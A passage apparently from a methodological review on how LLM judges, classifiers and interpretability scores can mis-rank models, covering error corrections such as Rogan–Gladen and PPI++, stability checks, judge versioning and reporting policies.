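| Qwen and Seed | +71.0 ± 3.6 | +61.8 ± 3.9 | +28.6 ± 4.6 | Yes |
| OLMo and Seed | +40.0 ± 4.6 | +34.8 ± 4.7 | +41.3 ± 4.6 | Yes |

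Four of the six pairs of models keep their order under all three classifiers, and both pairs that change order include Qwen. It would be fair to report that DeepSeek scores above OLMo and OLMo above Seed under every classifier, while Qwen's rank ranges from first to third. Across all twelve models, 49 of the 66 pairs keep their order, and 11 of the 17 pairs that change order involve Qwen3.5-27B or OLMo-3.1-32B.

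The margins account only for sampling error. Qwen leads OLMo by 27.0 points under the pipeline and trails by 12.7 under the Sonnet judge, and both gaps far exceed their margins. A study that used only one of these classifiers would have reported its ranking with confidence. The margins are also probably somewhat too narrow, because one question can produce several traces. This matters most for the 1.3-point gap between DeepSeek and Qwen.

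The pipeline includes the pattern search, so agreement among all three classifiers is closer to agreement between two. A stronger test would add a judge from another developer and give it exactly the same prompt as the Sonnet judge.

### Correcting a judge with human labels

Re-scoring shows that Qwen and OLMo change places, but not which order is right. If people label some of the answers under one definition, researchers can estimate a judge's error rates and correct for them. Solving the earlier formula for the true rate gives

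$$\text{true rate}=\frac{\text{observed rate}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

The Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening tests, adjusts a measured rate for the test's sensitivity and specificity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends it for LLM judges. If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 gives a harm rate of 0.27, the corrected rate is (0.27 + 0.8 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.10.

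*A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies by the judge's precision, which gives 0.09 in this example because that method doesn't count the harmful answers that the judge missed.

*Prediction-powered inference* takes the judge's rate on all the answers and adds the average amount by which people disagreed with it on a random sample:

$$\hat\theta=\hat p_{\text{all}}+(\bar h-\hat p_{\text{sample}})$$

Here $\hat p_{\text{all}}$ and $\hat p_{\text{sample}}$ are the judge's rates on all the answers and on the sample, and $\bar h$ is the human rate on the sample. If the judge flags 27% of all the answers and 28% of the sample, and people call 11% of the sample harmful, the estimate is 0.27 + 0.11 − 0.28 = 0.10. A refinement called PPI++ uses $\bar h+\lambda(\hat p_{\text{all}}-\hat p_{\text{sample}})$, with $\lambda$ chosen to give the narrowest interval. If the judge is only guessing, $\lambda$ is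 close to zero and the estimate is close to the human rate.

The methods differ greatly in precision. The next table assumes 200 human labels and enough judge-scored answers that chance no longer affects the judge's overall rate.

| Method | Answers that people label | Typical estimate and 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | None | 0.27 |
| Multiplying by precision | Flagged answers | 0.09 ± 0.02 |
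| Rogan–Gladen | Random answers | 0.10 ± 0.08 |
| People alone | Random answers | 0.10 ± 0.04 |
| PPI++ | Random answers | 0.10 ± 0.04 |

In this example, the Rogan–Gladen correction does worse than the 200 human labels alone, and PPI++ does only slightly better than those labels (0.037 against 0.042). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* derives the condition for the Rogan–Gladen correction to beat human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% even in the most favourable case, where half the answers are harmful. None of the seven judges the paper tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on pairs of chatbot answers, met this condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

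The Rogan–Gladen correction is more useful when the labels come from other data. Suppose 30% of the answers in an older labelled set are harmful. The same judge would flag 41% of that set, so the basic form of prediction-powered inference would estimate 0.27 + 0.30 − 0.41 = 0.16 for the new answers. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 0.10 if the judge's error rates had not changed.

Those error rates often differ between systems. This example uses the figures for system B from the section on theory. In that section, system A had a reported rate of 0.22, and the judge's specificity on it was 0.95. Correcting A with that specificity gives its true rate, 0.20. Correcting A with B's specificity of 0.8 gives 0.02/0.7, or about 0.03, which makes A look even safer relative to B than the raw scores did. Using one set of error rates for both systems divides the raw gap between them by Youden's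 J, which enlarges the gap even when the raw scores rank the systems in the wrong order.

Fiedler found this failure in real data. Mistral Large judged responses by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam questions whose correct answers are known. The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen in accuracy, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Estimate | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +0.3 |
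| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++ | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In biology, the shared correction indicated with high confidence that the worse model was better. PPI++ ranked the models correctly, but its interval did not contain the true value. With a judge this weak, PPI++ relies mostly on the labelled answers, so an unrepresentative sample of questions might explain the error.

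Fiedler proposes reporting J for each measured model, along with the difference in J between them, as a warning sign. In biology, J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, a clear warning. In mathematics, the values were 0.40 and 0.52, a difference that chance could explain, but the shared correction was still misleading. Equal values of J also don't guarantee equal error rates. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 has the same J as one with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, but at a true rate of 0.10, the first gives a measured rate of 0.27 and the second 0.17. Sensitivity and specificity for each system are therefore more informative than J alone, and Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting judge performance separately for each system and attack.

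Fiedler also asks researchers to state whether scores are raw or corrected, whether the compared models share labelled data, and which sources of randomness the intervals cover. If J is low or differs between models, Fiedler advises weakening the claim instead of picking the correction that gives the most favourable result.

### Checking a choice of items

For automated interpretability, van der Ben and colleagues propose a *Stability Check*. Researchers repeat the scoring several times while changing one factor, by default the random draw of examples, which takes the fewest resources to repeat. They then calculate the intraclass correlation, which should be at least 0.5, and the *lift*, which should be at least 2. The lift is the Jaccard index of two lists of top features (the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one) divided by the value expected from random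 lists.

The threshold for lift is lenient. With 250 features, two top-ten lists that share one feature have a Jaccard index of 1/19, or 0.053. Random lists average about 0.02, so the lift is roughly 2.5 and the lists pass, although nine of the ten features differ. Anyone who plans to study ten specific features needs a stricter rule, such as an overlap of at least half. For a claim about order, Spearman's correlation is a better measure than the intraclass correlation, because a shift in the overall level of the scores also lowers the intraclass correlation.

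Van der Ben and colleagues describe passing as a minimum condition for reliable comparison, not a guarantee of validity. They also give a *Minimum Reporting Checklist*:

| Field | What to report |
|---|---|
| Corpus | Name, size and subject matter |
| Sampling | Number of active examples and how the researchers selected them |
| Draws | Number of independent draws, with a single draw acknowledged as a limitation |
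| Explainer | Model name and version |
| Stability | Intraclass correlation, lift or both |

The study held the scorer fixed, and the checklist has no field for it. The checklist should also include the scorer's name, version and prompt.

### Versions and prompts

A closed judge can change while keeping the same name. *A Coin Flip for Safety* excluded proprietary models from the systems it attacked partly because companies often update or withdraw them without notice, and the same can happen to a judge. Suppose an update lowers a judge's specificity from 0.95 to 0.93 while its sensitivity stays at 0.9. For a system with a true harm rate of 0.10, the reported rate rises from 13.5% to 15.3%. A developer who tracks that system over time could mistake the increase for a decline in safety.

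A useful record therefore includes the judge's dated version, the full prompt, the sampling settings, the date and the route of access. Young gives the dated version of the Sonnet judge and publishes the prompts and the verdict on every trace, so others can check them. But the paper names both Anthropic's batch service and OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, as routes of access to that judge. Such details can help explain why a repeat run gave different results.

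A withdrawn model cannot be rerun from records alone. Researchers can detect changes in a judge by re-scoring a fixed set of outputs each time they use it. If the set also has human labels, they can switch to a replacement judge without new labelling. Fiedler notes that both the Rogan–Gladen correction and prediction-powered inference allow this, as long as the new judge scores the labelled set. Judges with downloadable weights avoid silent updates but may be less accurate.

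Some embedding models also take a written instruction, so a model's name alone doesn't fully specify the measurement. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, tested six such models on 11 tasks from the MTEB benchmark, with about 40 reasonable instructions per task. MTEB reports one score per task, from a single instruction. When bge-large used its best instructions and the others kept their defaults, it rose from fifth place to third. Any of the six could rank first if it used its best instructions and the others used their worst, including bge-small, which ranked last with default instructions. This extreme case would require one party to choose every instruction. The study ranked the embedding models themselves and did not test whether findings measured with them would change as much.

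### A range, the best instrument, an average or a standard

Young recommends reporting a range, such as 69.7% to 82.6% for the overall faithfulness rate. The extra cost can be small. The Sonnet judge cost $48.99 for all 10,276 traces, or about half a cent each. But adding a poor instrument, such as a keyword rule that matches almost nothing, would stretch the range towards zero without revealing anything about the models. The truth can also lie outside the range if all the instruments err in the same direction. Researchers should therefore justify each instrument and exclude any that does little better than guessing on labelled examples. They should also report how the models rank under each instrument. The ranges for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (89.9% to 97.6%) and Step-3.5-Flash (75.3% to 96.0%) overlap, yet DeepSeek scores higher under all three classifiers.

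Another policy is to use the instrument whose results best match human judgments. Collot and colleagues do this by selecting judges by balanced accuracy, and Zimmermann and colleagues' choice of DreamSim also fits this policy. It has the clearest justification because it uses outside evidence about which instrument is right. But it requires human labels, which may not carry over to new data. In Fiedler's study, Mistral Large's J ranged from 0.52 on Qwen's mathematics answers to 0.09 on Gemma's biology answers. The validation should use answers like those under study, from every measured system, and the human labelers should answer the question the researchers care about.

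Averaging several instruments reduces errors that differ between them. Slater and colleagues average three judges in their audits, and in Pombal and colleagues' tests the majority vote was at least as accurate as each of its five members. But on jailbreak outputs, *A Coin Flip for Safety* found no clear correlation between the average of several judges' scores and human ratings. An average also hides differences in how the instruments define what they measure. Averaging the pipeline and the Sonnet judge gives 83.6% for Qwen3.5-27B and 76.5% for OLMo-3.1-32B, so Qwen appears more faithful. But the two classifiers rank the models in opposite orders, and the average matches neither classifier's definition.

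A fixed standard makes results comparable across papers and years. Van der Ben and colleagues come closest to defending this policy by calling for shared reporting standards and warning against comparing unstable scores between papers without a standardised method. But everyone who uses the standard inherits its errors and has a reason to tune systems to it, as happened with the Inception distance. A standard can also favour some systems by accident, as MTEB's default instructions show. Fixing a set of instruments, such as the six-network ratio, spreads the risk but doesn't remove it if developers train on some of the six.

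The best policy depends on the claim. A harm rate that will inform a decision about releasing a model needs human labels on that model's own answers. A leaderboard needs a fixed measuring model, preferably with downloadable weights, and a second one to show which rankings hold when the measuring model changes. People can often check a short list of features or units directly, which may take less work than validating another measuring model.
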